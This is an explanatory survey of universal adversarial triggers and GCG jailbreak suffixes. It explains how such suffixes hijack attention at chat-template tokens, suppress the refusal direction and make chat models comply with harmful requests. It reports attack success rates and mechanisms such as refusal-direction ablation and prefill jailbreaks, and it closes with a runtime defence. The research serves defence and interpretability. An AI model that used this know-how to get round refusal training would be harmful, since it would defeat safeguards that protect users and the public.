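# Defending language models against universal adversarial triggers by using what is known of how they work

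## What a universal trigger is, and what it means to explain one

A universal adversarial trigger is a short, fixed string of text that pushes a language model towards the same unwanted behaviour when added to almost any input. The string is often gibberish to a human reader. Early work, from 2019, mostly used such strings to make models mislabel sentences or answer questions wrongly. Since 2023, most research has been on triggers that make chat models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Researchers have worked out part of what these strings do inside a model, and some have built defences on that knowledge, but researchers disagree about whether it makes defences better.

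### Definition

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, defined a universal trigger as the token string $t$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{t}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(t; x))\right]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is an input from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ (say, all the questions that users might ask), and $f(t; x)$ is the model's output given the trigger $t$ and the input together. The target behaviour is $\tilde{y}$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ decreases as the output gets closer to it. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ makes the trigger universal, because one string has to do well on average over the whole distribution, including inputs that the attacker has never seen. In an input-specific attack,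 the attacker looks for a string with $f(t; x) = \tilde{y}$ for a single $x$, and that string may not work on other inputs.

A trigger at the start of the input is called a prefix, and one at the end is called a suffix. A trigger's universality is the share of tested instructions on which it succeeds, which is usually well below 100% on chat models. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) made 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google. They made each suffix to target a single harmful instruction, then tested it on 741 instructions. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60%.

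The suffixes in that study, and in most of the work on chat models, come from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG builds a suffix by repeatedly swapping single tokens, using the model's gradients to find swaps that make compliance more likely. The attacker therefore needs white-box access, meaning the ability to read the model's weights and gradients. Once the suffix is built, anyone who can type a prompt can copy and use it.

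A trigger that works across many inputs may not transfer to other models, and the evidence for transfer is much weaker than the first reports suggested. Zou and colleagues reported an attack success rate (ASR, the share of attack prompts that obtain the unwanted behaviour) of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with suffixes built on open models, but only 2.1% on Claude. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested transfer on 13 open models and found that it was not consistent, sometimes not even between two sizes of the same model. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested universal GCG strings that had an ASR of 47.5% on the open model Qwen3-4B. Their ASR was 36.0% on the larger Qwen3-32B, 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and less than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Keeping a model's weights private therefore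 gives some protection, and the hard case for a defender is an attacker with white-box access.

Hand-written jailbreaks and backdoor triggers resemble universal triggers. A hand-written jailbreak is a prompt that a person composes, and it works through its meaning, for example by setting up a fictional scenario. People can reuse these prompts too, but a universal trigger is produced by a search, and reading it usually doesn't explain why it works. A backdoor trigger is a string that someone plants by tampering with the model's training, so that the string later sets off a behaviour they chose. Because the planter knows the exact string, planted triggers are a convenient test of what a defender could do with full knowledge. Nobody plants an ordinary universal trigger, and the developer does not know it in advance.

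### The first explanation and the first remedy

Wallace and colleagues studied triggers partly to analyze models. A string that works regardless of the input must exploit something general about the model, which they tried to identify. Their clearest case was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In models trained on SNLI, a standard dataset of such pairs, adding one word to the start of every hypothesis cut accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.94% to 0.55%. Accuracy fell almost as much on neutral pairs, but only some 10 to 20 points on contradiction pairs. The researchers used two models to search for the words, and a third model that they left out of the search lost the most accuracy.

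The explanation lay in the training data. Certain words in SNLI's hypotheses occur with certain labels far more often than chance would predict, and a model can score well by learning these associations without comparing the sentences. Wallace and colleagues ranked the words by pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would if they were independent, and found the trigger words near the top. They then used three high-ranking words as triggers, without any search, and entailment accuracy on one model fell to between 1.45% and 3.77%. They also suggested why triggers could hardly ever push a model *towards* entailment. The shortcut for that label seems to be word overlap between hypothesis and premise, and a fixed word cannot increase overlap with unseen premises.

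Later studies support this account. *MINIMAL* (2021) found that triggers built from hypotheses alone work as well as triggers built from both premises and hypotheses, as one would expect if the models barely use the premise. *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (2022) studied a different task, detecting unfair clauses in terms of service, and again picked words from training-data statistics without using the model. The words worked as triggers, though less well than those from a proper search.

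The explanation was less complete for the other tasks. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, triggers that Wallace and colleagues assembled from statistically typical words did barely better than a simple baseline. Triggers for SQuAD seemed to work partly because the models select a phrase of the right type, such as a date for a "when" question. When Wallace and colleagues cut every question down to its question word, the triggers succeeded 96 to 100% of the time. The triggers for GPT-2, an early text-generating model, were nonsense strings, and the researchers offered no comparable explanation for them.

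Still, SNLI was the first case in which an explanation of universal triggers suggested a remedy, which was to clean or rebalance the data if the fault lay there. Wallace and colleagues left defence to future work, and Verma and Agarwal (2024) tried a version of this remedy in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*. They trained a small classifier on SNLI, then briefly on 6,000 further examples, all correctly labelled and half with trigger words in front of the hypothesis.

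| Accuracy (%) | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair, no trigger | 90.23 | 86.70 | 91.06 |
| Before the repair, with trigger | 25.78 | 25.76 | 83.63 |
| After the repair, no trigger | 88.92 | 84.81 | 91.16 |
| After the repair, with trigger | 90.13 | 87.53 | 91.96 |

The repair appears to cure the model completely with a loss of one or two points, but only in a static test, which uses triggers made before the defence existed. The triggers in the test came from the same search as those in the repair data, and Verma and Agarwal did not search for new ones against the repaired model. Oddly, the last two rows show the repaired model doing slightly better with a trigger than without one in every class. That may be noise, but it could also mean that the model has learned a new shortcut, using the trigger words as a hint to the right answer.

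Changing how a model learns from the data, so that it relies less on the shortcuts in general, avoids that worry. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) did this on SNLI and kept accuracy nearly level (89.10% against 89.30%), but its measure of reliance on the shortcuts fell only from 49.85% to 45.00%.

Triggers still work against newer decision-making models. *FlipJev* (2026) searched for one suffix per dataset that would flip a model's verdicts on documents. Across nine datasets, the suffixes flipped the verdict on 114 of 264 documents not used in the search, while none flipped without a suffix.

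### What happens inside a chat model

To explain why a chat model complies with a harmful request, we have to look at the model's computation. The model has not confused two labels, and there are no labels for which we could count how often each word occurs. The explanation therefore requires a short description of how the computation runs.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers, for every token in its input. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. The model consists of a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to the vector. In the notation of Ben-Tov and colleagues, the vector of token $j$ after layer $\ell$ is

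$$X_j^{(\ell)} = X_j^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{MLP}\left(X_j^{(\ell-1)}\right) + Y_j^{(\ell)}$$

The MLP is a small network that processes each token on its own. The last term is the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens:

$$Y_j^{(\ell)} = \sum_{i \le j} \sum_{h} A_{j,i}^{(\ell,h)}\, X_i^{(\ell-1)}\, W_{VO}^{(\ell,h)}$$

(This leaves out some normalisation.) Attention has several parallel units, or heads, numbered by $h$. For each token $j$, a head gives every token $i$ up to and including $j$ a weight $A$ between 0 and 1. It multiplies token $i$'s vector by the fixed matrix $W_{VO}$, scales the result by $A$, and adds it to the vector of token $j$. Attention is the only part of the model that carries information from one token to another, so a suffix can affect the reply only through attention. Because attention's output is a sum, a researcher can measure how much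 of it came from the user's request and how much from the suffix.

Before a chat model sees a user's message, software wraps it in a template. The chat-template tokens are the formatting tokens between the user's message and the model's reply, which mark the end of one turn and the start of the next. They are the same in every conversation, and the user can't change them. The model computes the first word of its reply at the last of these tokens, so the vector there has to hold whatever makes the model more likely to refuse or comply. A successful GCG suffix supplies an unusually large part of what attention writes into these tokens. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking.

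Refusal comes from safety training. A model first learns to continue text from the internet, including harmful text, and its developers then train it further to decline harmful requests. They may have it imitate good refusals (supervised fine-tuning) or train it on comparisons between better and worse replies (preference optimisation). Meade and colleagues found that models trained only with supervised fine-tuning refused plain harmful requests but gave way easily to triggers, while models trained with preference optimisation were hard to break even when the search for triggers ran directly on them.

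That result calls for some caution, because Meade and colleagues made only three triggers for each model or group of models, and they acknowledged that successful triggers might exist that GCG does not reliably find. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues later made 10,000 suffixes per model for *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025). On Llama 2, which Meade and colleagues had counted as robust, some suffixes that worked on one request also worked on others. Preference optimisation therefore appears to make triggers rarer but not eliminate them.

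### The refusal direction

If refusal depends on the vectors at the end of the prompt, one can look for its mark there. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues did so in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran a model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, averaged the residual-stream vectors of each set, and subtracted. As Ball and colleagues restate it, with $n$ harmful and $m$ harmless prompts and $a$ for the vector at the final token, the refusal direction at layer $\ell$ is

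$$v_{\text{refusal}}^{\ell} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_{\text{harm}}^{i,\ell} \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_{\text{harmless}}^{j,\ell}$$

A difference of averages could reflect anything that distinguishes the two sets, such as topic or tone. So Arditi and colleagues intervened. Writing $\hat{r}$ for the direction scaled to length 1 and $h$ for a vector inside the running model, one can remove the direction or add it:

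$$\tilde{h} = h - (\hat{r}^{\top} h)\,\hat{r} \qquad\qquad \tilde{h} = h + \alpha\,\hat{r}$$

Removing the direction made the models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This held across 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. The method is still in routine use. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), for example, extracted the direction from the newer Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and ran both operations as a check before using the direction for its own measurements.

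The dot product of a vector with the refusal direction measures how strongly the model tends towards refusal. To study triggers, one can compute it with and without a suffix.

Work since 2024 has complicated the picture of a single refusal direction. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two of the main corrections. Wollschläger and colleagues found whole families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness, read at the user's instruction, from a direction for refusal, read after it. They showed that a jailbreak can suppress the refusal direction while leaving the harmfulness direction in place. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 sets of refusals and found them geometrically distinct, although steering a model along any of them had much the same effect. The refusal direction is therefore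 a dependable way to control refusal, but it is probably not the whole mechanism. The finding about harmfulness should interest defenders most, because it suggests that a model may still represent a request as harmful even when a suffix has stopped it from refusing.

### Four grades of evidence

The weakest evidence for an explanation of a trigger is correlation, where something inside the model varies with the trigger's success. Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) offered an early explanation based on this kind of evidence in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* They compared GPT-2's internal vectors for a trigger with its vectors for various kinds of text, and found that the trigger lay close to the text it had been built to elicit. They suggested that the model may "see" the gibberish as a meaningful sentence of that kind. They did not test this by intervening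 on the model, and they warned that their way of compressing the vectors for comparison might give an incomplete picture. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) also distinguishes between methods that only observe a model's activations and methods that change them and watch the output.

Knockout removes part of a model's computation to test whether a behaviour depends on it. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from the suffix to one group of later tokens at a time, in every layer, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They counted how many attacks failed. If blocking one path stops the attack and blocking the others mostly does not, the attack needs that path. The comparison is essential because crude enough damage to a model will stop almost any behaviour.

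Patching inserts an internal state instead of removing one. The researcher runs the model twice, once where the behaviour occurs and once where it does not, and copies a chosen internal state from the first run into the second. If the behaviour then appears, that state was enough to produce it. Ben-Tov and colleagues paired successful and failed attacks on the same instruction and copied only attention's output at the chat-template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one. In most cases, the failed attack then succeeded.

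Patching results are easy to over-interpret. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cites a demonstration by Makelov and colleagues that a patch can produce the right output through components that are dormant in normal operation. Such a patch reveals a way to cause the behaviour, but not how the model actually produces it. *Position* (2026) lists the absence of dormant parallel circuits among the assumptions that patching studies rarely state. Patching one site at a time can also miss effects that depend on two sites together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) screened 185 runs on three models, and in 171 of them the interaction in question was over ten times more visible when both sites changed at once. This is less of a concern for the suffix experiment, which patched all the template tokens and all layers together, but that patch could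 still have worked through dormant components.

The remaining grade, predicting new cases, matters most for defence. The SNLI explanation passed such a test when words chosen from a frequency table turned out to be triggers. The results for chat models are weaker so far. Ball and colleagues reasoned that requests more closely aligned with a model's refusal direction should be harder to jailbreak, and tested this by having a model rephrase each request ten ways. The correlation had the predicted sign on both models they tried, but it was only −0.08 on one and −0.18 on the other.

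No single grade of evidence is enough to establish an explanation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls for three results together: patching restores the behaviour, removal destroys it, and the effect carries over to examples outside the original study. A defence built on an explanation tests the third. If the explanation is right, interfering with the mechanism should stop triggers that nobody has yet seen, without much loss of utility, the model's ability to do ordinary tasks.

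Researchers disagree about what this means for defence. Ben-Tov and colleagues hold that knowing where a suffix acts lets a defender weaken it there with little harm to the model's usefulness. Others prefer defences that don't depend on an explanation of the mechanism being right, such as filtering out gibberish before the model reads it. Still others expect any fixed defence to fall to an adaptive attack, one whose designer knows the defence and optimises against it. Zou and colleagues leaned towards this view in 2023, citing the long and mostly unsuccessful effort to defend image classifiers against similar attacks.

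## How a universal suffix overrides refusal inside the model

Attention only brings in information from earlier tokens, and a suffix comes after the user's request. The vectors that the model computes for the words of the request are therefore exactly the same with the suffix as without it. If those vectors mark the request as harmful, the suffix can't erase the mark. It can only change what the model does with the request further on, at the chat-template tokens and in the reply. (A prefix is under no such limit, and *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) found that GCG produces effective prefixes too.)

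Ben-Tov and colleagues found where the change happens and how to measure its size. Two other studies examined which of the suffix's tokens cause it and how the model's vectors move as a result.

### The path from the suffix to the template tokens

A suffix could affect the reply through the template tokens. Every word of the reply can also attend to the suffix directly, so the suffix could in principle keep steering the model as it writes.

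The knockout experiment separates these routes. When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention from the suffix to the template tokens, nearly all of the 1,000 previously successful attacks failed, even though the reply tokens could still attend to the suffix. So the critical step happens before the model writes anything. They call the mechanism "shallow" because it depends on the last few tokens before the reply.

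Knockout shows that the attacks need this path. The patching experiment suggests the path is also mostly enough, since most patched attacks succeeded even though the prompt still contained a suffix that didn't work.

However, a patch can change a model's behaviour just by disrupting it. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found this problem when studying a different attack, the prefill jailbreak, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the reply and the model continues from there. Copying a full residual-stream vector into the attacked run restored refusal in 100% of cases. Copying in the average vector from harmless prompts did the same, so the first result was not evidence of anything specific to harm. The study's knockout experiment gave stronger evidence. Blocking early attention from the reply to the pre-written words raised refusals from 3% to 24%, while blocking the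 same amount of attention elsewhere, as a control, resulted in 1%.

The same worry applies in a milder form to the suffix experiment, where a foreign attention output might break refusal just by disturbing the template tokens. Patching in the output from another failed attack could test this, since it should disturb the tokens about as much without producing compliance. I don't expect disruption to explain most of the result, because a disrupted model tends to produce poor text and these attacks count as successes only if the model complies.

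The suffix still depended on the template tokens when Ben-Tov and colleagues began the reply for the model. It must therefore do more than elicit a few agreeable opening words that the model then continues consistently. If that were all it did, blocking the path would hardly matter once those words were in place.

### The dominance score

These experiments show which path matters, but not how much the suffix contributes through it. Attention weights are a poor measure of that, because a token can receive a large weight even when its vector is close to zero after multiplication by the head's matrix. Ben-Tov and colleagues instead measured what each group of tokens contributes to attention's output.

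Let $T$ be a group of tokens, such as the suffix. Its contribution to attention's output at token $j$ in layer $\ell$ is the part of the sum that comes from $T$:

$$Y_{j \leftarrow T}^{(\ell)} = \sum_{i \in T} \sum_{h} A_{j,i}^{(\ell,h)}\, X_i^{(\ell-1)}\, W_{VO}^{(\ell,h)}$$

The dominance score is the dot product of this contribution with the total output, divided by the squared length of the total:

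$$D_j^{(\ell)}(T) = \frac{\left\langle Y_{j \leftarrow T}^{(\ell)},\; Y_j^{(\ell)} \right\rangle}{\left\lVert Y_j^{(\ell)} \right\rVert^2}$$

Real vectors have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose that at the last template token the suffix contributes (3, 1), the instruction contributes (0.5, −0.5), and all other tokens together contribute (0.5, 0.5). The total is (4, 1), with squared length 16 + 1 = 17.

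| Token group | Contribution | Dot product with (4, 1) | Dominance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | (3, 1) | 12 + 1 = 13 | 13/17 = 0.76 |
| Instruction | (0.5, −0.5) | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.5/17 = 0.09 |
| Other tokens | (0.5, 0.5) | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 2.5/17 = 0.15 |
| Total | (4, 1) | 17 | 1.00 |

The suffix supplies about three quarters of the output here, and the harmful request less than a tenth. The scores always add up to 1 because the contributions add up to the total. Unlike ordinary shares, though, a score is negative when a group's contribution points against the total, and another group can then score above 1. If the suffix contributed (5, 1) and everything else (−1, 0), the total would again be (4, 1), but the scores would be 1.24 and −0.24.

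The score measures hijacking, and GCG suffixes score unusually high at the template tokens. The researchers' defence, hijacking suppression, is meant to lower the score.

The score measures only how much of the output comes from the suffix, not what the suffix adds to it. In the example, the suffix would move the vector 3 units away from refusal if the refusal direction were (−1, 0) and 1 unit towards refusal if it were (0, 1), but the score would be 0.76 in both cases. So a long harmless sentence at the end of a prompt could in principle dominate the template tokens without making the model more compliant.

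### Stronger hijackers are usually more universal

Ben-Tov and colleagues found that Gemma2-2B suffixes with stronger hijacking tended to be more universal. The Spearman correlation, which compares how the two measures rank the suffixes, was 0.55 at layer 20 of 26. For Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5, it was 0.62 at layer 21.

The 1,200 suffixes come from only 300 GCG runs, with intermediate steps of a run counted as separate suffixes. Suffixes from the same run are likely to resemble each other, so the effective sample is smaller than 1,200. If the 300 runs are treated as the independent observations, the standard formula gives a 95% interval of 0.47 to 0.62 for the Gemma2 correlation. Treating all 1,200 suffixes as independent gives 0.51 to 0.59. Both intervals are well above zero, so the correlation is unlikely to be due to chance.

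The correlation of 0.55 is also moderate. The ranking by hijacking accounts for about 30% (0.55 squared) of the variation in the ranking by universality. If the data are roughly normal, the stronger hijacker of two randomly chosen suffixes will be the more universal one about seven times in ten. A defender who looked only at hijacking would misjudge how universal many suffixes are.

Some of the remaining variation may be noise, but some probably reflects the direction of what the suffix writes, which the dominance score does not measure. Differences between instructions could also matter, since a suffix that narrowly overcomes refusal on easy requests may fail on harder ones even if it dominates the template tokens in both cases.

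Suffixes built to hijack more strongly were up to five times as universal in some cases, which is evidence that hijacking causes universality. A correlation between the two would not be enough to show this, because a longer search could increase both.

### Attention sinks

Attention sinks may help explain why template tokens take so much from a string of gibberish. These sinks are tokens that receive disproportionate attention from later tokens, whatever their meaning. Within each head, the weights that a token gives to the tokens it can see must add up to 1. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* explains that when a head has nothing useful to attend to, the weight still has to go somewhere, and most of it goes to the first few tokens. Gu, Pang and colleagues found such sinks in language models generally, including small ones.

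Other tokens, including punctuation marks, can also become sinks. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* examined 11 model families and found weaker sinks that form mainly in the middle layers and last for a varying number of layers. Particular MLPs create them by turning a token's vector towards the main sink's direction. This matters for suffixes because a token can attract a lot of attention without being at the start of the text or having any special role.

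*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* (ICML 2026) found that tokens in adversarial suffixes are prone to becoming attention sinks. Amplifying the influence of these sinks raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it cut attack success by up to 84%. These percentages are relative, so an attack that worked half the time would work 8% of the time after an 84% cut. They are the largest effects observed, so typical effects may be much smaller.

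Even so, this is stronger evidence about the size of the suffix's influence than the correlation with universality, because the researchers changed the influence and the attack's success rose and fell with it. The result held on several models and for several kinds of suffix attack, not only GCG.

Gu and colleagues suggest that ordinary attention sinks mostly store spare attention and may add little to the output. Such a sink would have a large attention weight but a dominance score near zero, so it could hardly override anything. Sinks can therefore explain hijacking only if the ones in a suffix add substantially to the output.

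Two studies of ordinary sinks make this plausible. According to *Attention Sinks*, a sink catches the attention of a sequence of tokens and tags them all with a common direction, which the model can use later. *Contribution Weights* (2026) found that a sink's contribution tends to point against those of meaningful tokens. The study set the first token's contribution to zero in layers 2 to 30 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and concluded that the sink normally keeps weakly attended tokens from adding noise. If a sink inside a suffix opposed the harmful request in the same way, it would dampen the request's contribution as well as adding its own. Neither study tested suffixes, so this remains a conjecture.

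*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* finds that the contributions of the suffix's attention sinks lie along the refusal direction, with the sign that reduces refusal. These reductions accumulate from layer to layer, so no single layer has to produce the whole effect.

### How far a suffix moves the model from refusal

Ball and colleagues studied the same movement by measuring where the model's vector lies at the end of the prompt, with and without the suffix. They used these measurements to predict when a suffix built for one request would work on another, but did not study how the suffix gets its influence.

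Researchers took 100 harmful questions from JailbreakBench, a standard test set, and built 100 suffixes for each question on each of four open models. They then tried every suffix on the other 99 questions, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. A larger Llama model judged the replies, and a human checker agreed with it on 98.65% of a sample of 2,000 replies.

Write $r$ for the refusal direction, $a_i$ for the vector at the end of request $i$, and $a_{ij}$ for the vector at the end of the same request with suffix $j$ added. The researchers defined three quantities. Refusal connectivity is how far the request alone lies along the refusal direction:

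$$s_i = \langle a_i, r \rangle$$

Suffix push is how much of this the suffix takes away:

$$\Delta_{ij} = \langle a_i, r \rangle - \langle a_{ij}, r \rangle$$

Orthogonal shift is the distance the vector moves sideways, at right angles to the refusal direction. With $p(a)$ for the part of $a$ that lies along $r$, it is

$$\delta_{ij} = \left\lVert \big(a_{ij} - p(a_{ij})\big) - \big(a_i - p(a_i)\big) \right\rVert$$

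For example, if $r$ is (1, 0) and a suffix moves the vector from (5, 2) to (1, 5), the connectivity is 5, the push is 4 and the orthogonal shift is 3.

For comparison, the researchers also measured how similar in meaning each new request was to the one the suffix was built for. They fitted logistic regressions, which model the logarithm of the odds of success (the log-odds) as a weighted sum of the predictors, and accounted for differences in how easy the requests were and how strong the suffixes were. In the table below, each coefficient is the change in the log-odds when a predictor rises by one standard deviation. An asterisk marks values that are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

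| | Qwen2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Each predictor alone** | | | | |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Refusal connectivity | 0.31* | −1.54 | 0.08* | 0.07* |
| Suffix push | 2.59 | 2.87 | 3.56 | 1.28 |
| Orthogonal shift | 1.44 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| **Last three together** | | | | |
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18* |
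| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| **Share of variation explained** | | | | |
| By similarity alone | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| By the last three together | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.19 |

Push is the most consistent predictor of success. On Qwen, the combined regression predicts about a 3% chance of success for a typical request and suffix, and about 39% when push is one standard deviation higher. On Llama 3.2, the same increase raises the predicted chance only from 0.14% to 0.41%. Successes are rare on Llama 3.2, and the three quantities explain them much less well.

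Connectivity alone predicts success only on Vicuna, but in the combined regression it has a clear negative effect on Qwen and Llama 2 as well. This may follow from the definitions. Connectivity measures where a request starts along the refusal direction, and push is that starting position minus the final one. If success depended only on the final position, a regression containing both would give push a positive coefficient and connectivity a negative one, which is the pattern in all four columns. Success seems to depend on how much of the refusal component is left when the model starts to reply, so a request that starts further along the refusal direction needs a bigger push.

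The orthogonal shift is harder to interpret. Its coefficient is positive on every model when used on its own, but turns negative on Vicuna and Llama 2 once push is added to the regression. Suffixes that move the vector a long way may simply tend to move it in all directions. The shift also measures only how far the vector moves sideways, so two suffixes could have the same score while moving it in opposite directions.

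Similarity of meaning explains at most 5% of the variation. This fits well with hijacking, because if a suffix mostly replaces what the template tokens would otherwise take from the request, the request's subject should matter little. A suffix that worked by interacting with the subject should transfer mainly to requests on similar subjects. Ball and colleagues also found suffixes that failed on the request they were built for but worked on others.

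Earlier work partly predicts the results of these regressions. Arditi and colleagues had already shown that the refusal direction controls refusal, so a model whose vector has moved away from it should comply. The regressions also show that GCG suffixes work largely by causing this movement, although they could have obtained compliance in some other way that left the refusal component unchanged.

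Correlations in the rephrasing test were weak. In another small intervention, suffixes built to push harder succeeded slightly more often on Llama 3.2, at best 2.1% of the time compared with 1.4%. Push also predicted which suffixes from Llama 3.2 would work on Qwen, but too few suffixes from Qwen worked on Llama 3.2 for the regression to detect an effect.

### One chain of causes

Together, the three accounts suggest the following sequence. The search finds tokens that attract heavy attention from later tokens. These tokens supply most of what attention adds to the template tokens, and their contribution reduces the refusal component there. Too little of that component remains when the model computes its first word, so the model complies.

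| Step | Main evidence | How well tested |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix tokens become attention sinks, and this makes the attack work | Strengthening or weakening the sinks changes attack success | By intervention, on several models |
| The suffix acts through the template tokens | Knockout and patching by Ben-Tov and colleagues | By intervention |
| More dominance there makes a suffix more universal | Spearman correlations of 0.55 and 0.62; stronger hijackers built on purpose | Mostly by correlation |
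| Dominance at the template tokens produces the push away from refusal | The sinks' contributions reduce the refusal component; successful suffixes push hard | Largely inferred |
| Less of the refusal component leads to compliance | Arditi and colleagues removed and added the direction | By intervention, though without suffixes |

The fourth step has the weakest evidence because Ben-Tov and colleagues measured dominance while Ball and colleagues measured push, using different suffixes and mostly different models. The sink study comes closest to connecting the two measures, since it traces the suffix's influence as far as the refusal direction. A direct test would measure both for the same suffixes, check whether dominance predicts push, and then reduce the suffix's contribution to see whether the refusal component recovers by the expected amount. It would also show whether push explains the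 variation in universality that dominance does not.

Other findings suggest that the chain is a simplification. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found that jailbreaks suppress a particular set of attention heads in the early layers. Suppressing a few of these heads directly was enough to make models comply with requests they normally refuse. The attack's tokens drove the suppression, which agrees with the general picture. But it happened well before layer 20, where Ben-Tov and colleagues reported their correlation for Gemma2. The dominance they measured late in the model may partly result from this earlier suppression.

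A single refusal direction may also hide several separate processes. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) describes the prevailing view that jailbreaks reduce a prompt's harmfulness component, shift attention off the harmful request and move the model's vectors into regions associated with acceptance. The study adds that a jailbreak can work by silencing a safety feature, an internal signal that normally leads to refusal, without activating anything harmful. Measuring push would detect the loss of such a signal but could not identify which one was lost.

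Researchers also disagree about whether a jailbroken model still represents the request as harmful. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found that effective jailbreaks of various kinds lower the model's perception of harmfulness. But *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* found attention heads in the middle layers that keep signalling harm even when the attack succeeds. Part of the disagreement may come from measuring at different points in the prompt. A suffix can lower the harmfulness represented at the end of the prompt, but it can't change what the model represents at the words of the request, which come before it.

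*Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) studied attacks that alter the request itself, rather than adding a suffix, by splitting the same text into unusual tokens. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal vectors, then did worse than chance at telling harmful from harmless requests, although another probe could still identify the topic. Even so, the model could still turn the refusal direction into a refusal. Adding the direction back from the end of the prompt onwards made the model refuse again, while adding a random direction of the same length left it complying with 92.5% of the harmful requests.

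## Suppressing the mechanism while the model runs

A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10^100 forms, so no defender can list the dangerous ones in advance. But if every suffix that works has to act through the same few template tokens, weakening that route should stop even triggers that nobody has built yet. The defender can do this while the model runs, without changing any weights.

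The strongest argument for defending at the mechanism is that it can be suppressed while the model runs, without changing the weights. Such a defence is easy to adjust, and easy to switch off if it causes trouble. It also avoids retraining, which can go badly wrong. When Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all of Llama 3.1 on 120 prompts, half of them harmful, in *AttentionSwitch*, the retrained model rejected 97% of attacks but answered only 10% of ordinary requests, compared with 99% before. Developers with more data can avoid a collapse like this.

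### Turning down the suffix's contribution

Ben-Tov and colleagues designed hijacking suppression to weaken this route. For every prompt, the method does the following:

1. Take all the contributions that attention carries from the tokens of the user's message to the chat-template tokens.
2. Pick the 1% with the highest attention scores.
3. Multiply those by 0.1 and leave the others unchanged.

In a model with 26 layers of eight heads each, a message of 40 tokens followed by five template tokens gives 41,600 contributions, and the method scales down 416 of them. The defender doesn't need to know where the request ends and the suffix begins, or even whether there is a suffix. However, the method also scales down 416 contributions for a harmless message of the same length.

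In the earlier numerical example, the suffix contributed (3, 1) to attention's output at the last template token. Suppose the method scales all of that down to (0.3, 0.1). The total falls from (4, 1) to (1.3, 0.1), and the dominance scores change as follows:

| Token group | Contribution after scaling | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Instruction | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.09 | 0.35 |
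| Other tokens | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.15 | 0.41 |

The instruction's contribution is unchanged, but its share almost quadruples because the total is now much smaller. If the refusal direction were (−1, 0), the suffix would push the vector 0.3 units away from refusal instead of 3.

This simplifies the top-1% rule. The actual rule selects single tokens in single heads, so it will usually miss part of what the suffix contributes and may also select part of the request. It also selects tokens by attention score, not by how much they contribute.

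Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the method on three models:

| Model | ASR without the defence | ASR with the defence | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 | 60% | 9.3% | 6.5 times |
| Qwen2.5 | 60% | 16.3% | 3.7 times |
| Llama 3.1 | 60% | 23.7% | 2.5 times |

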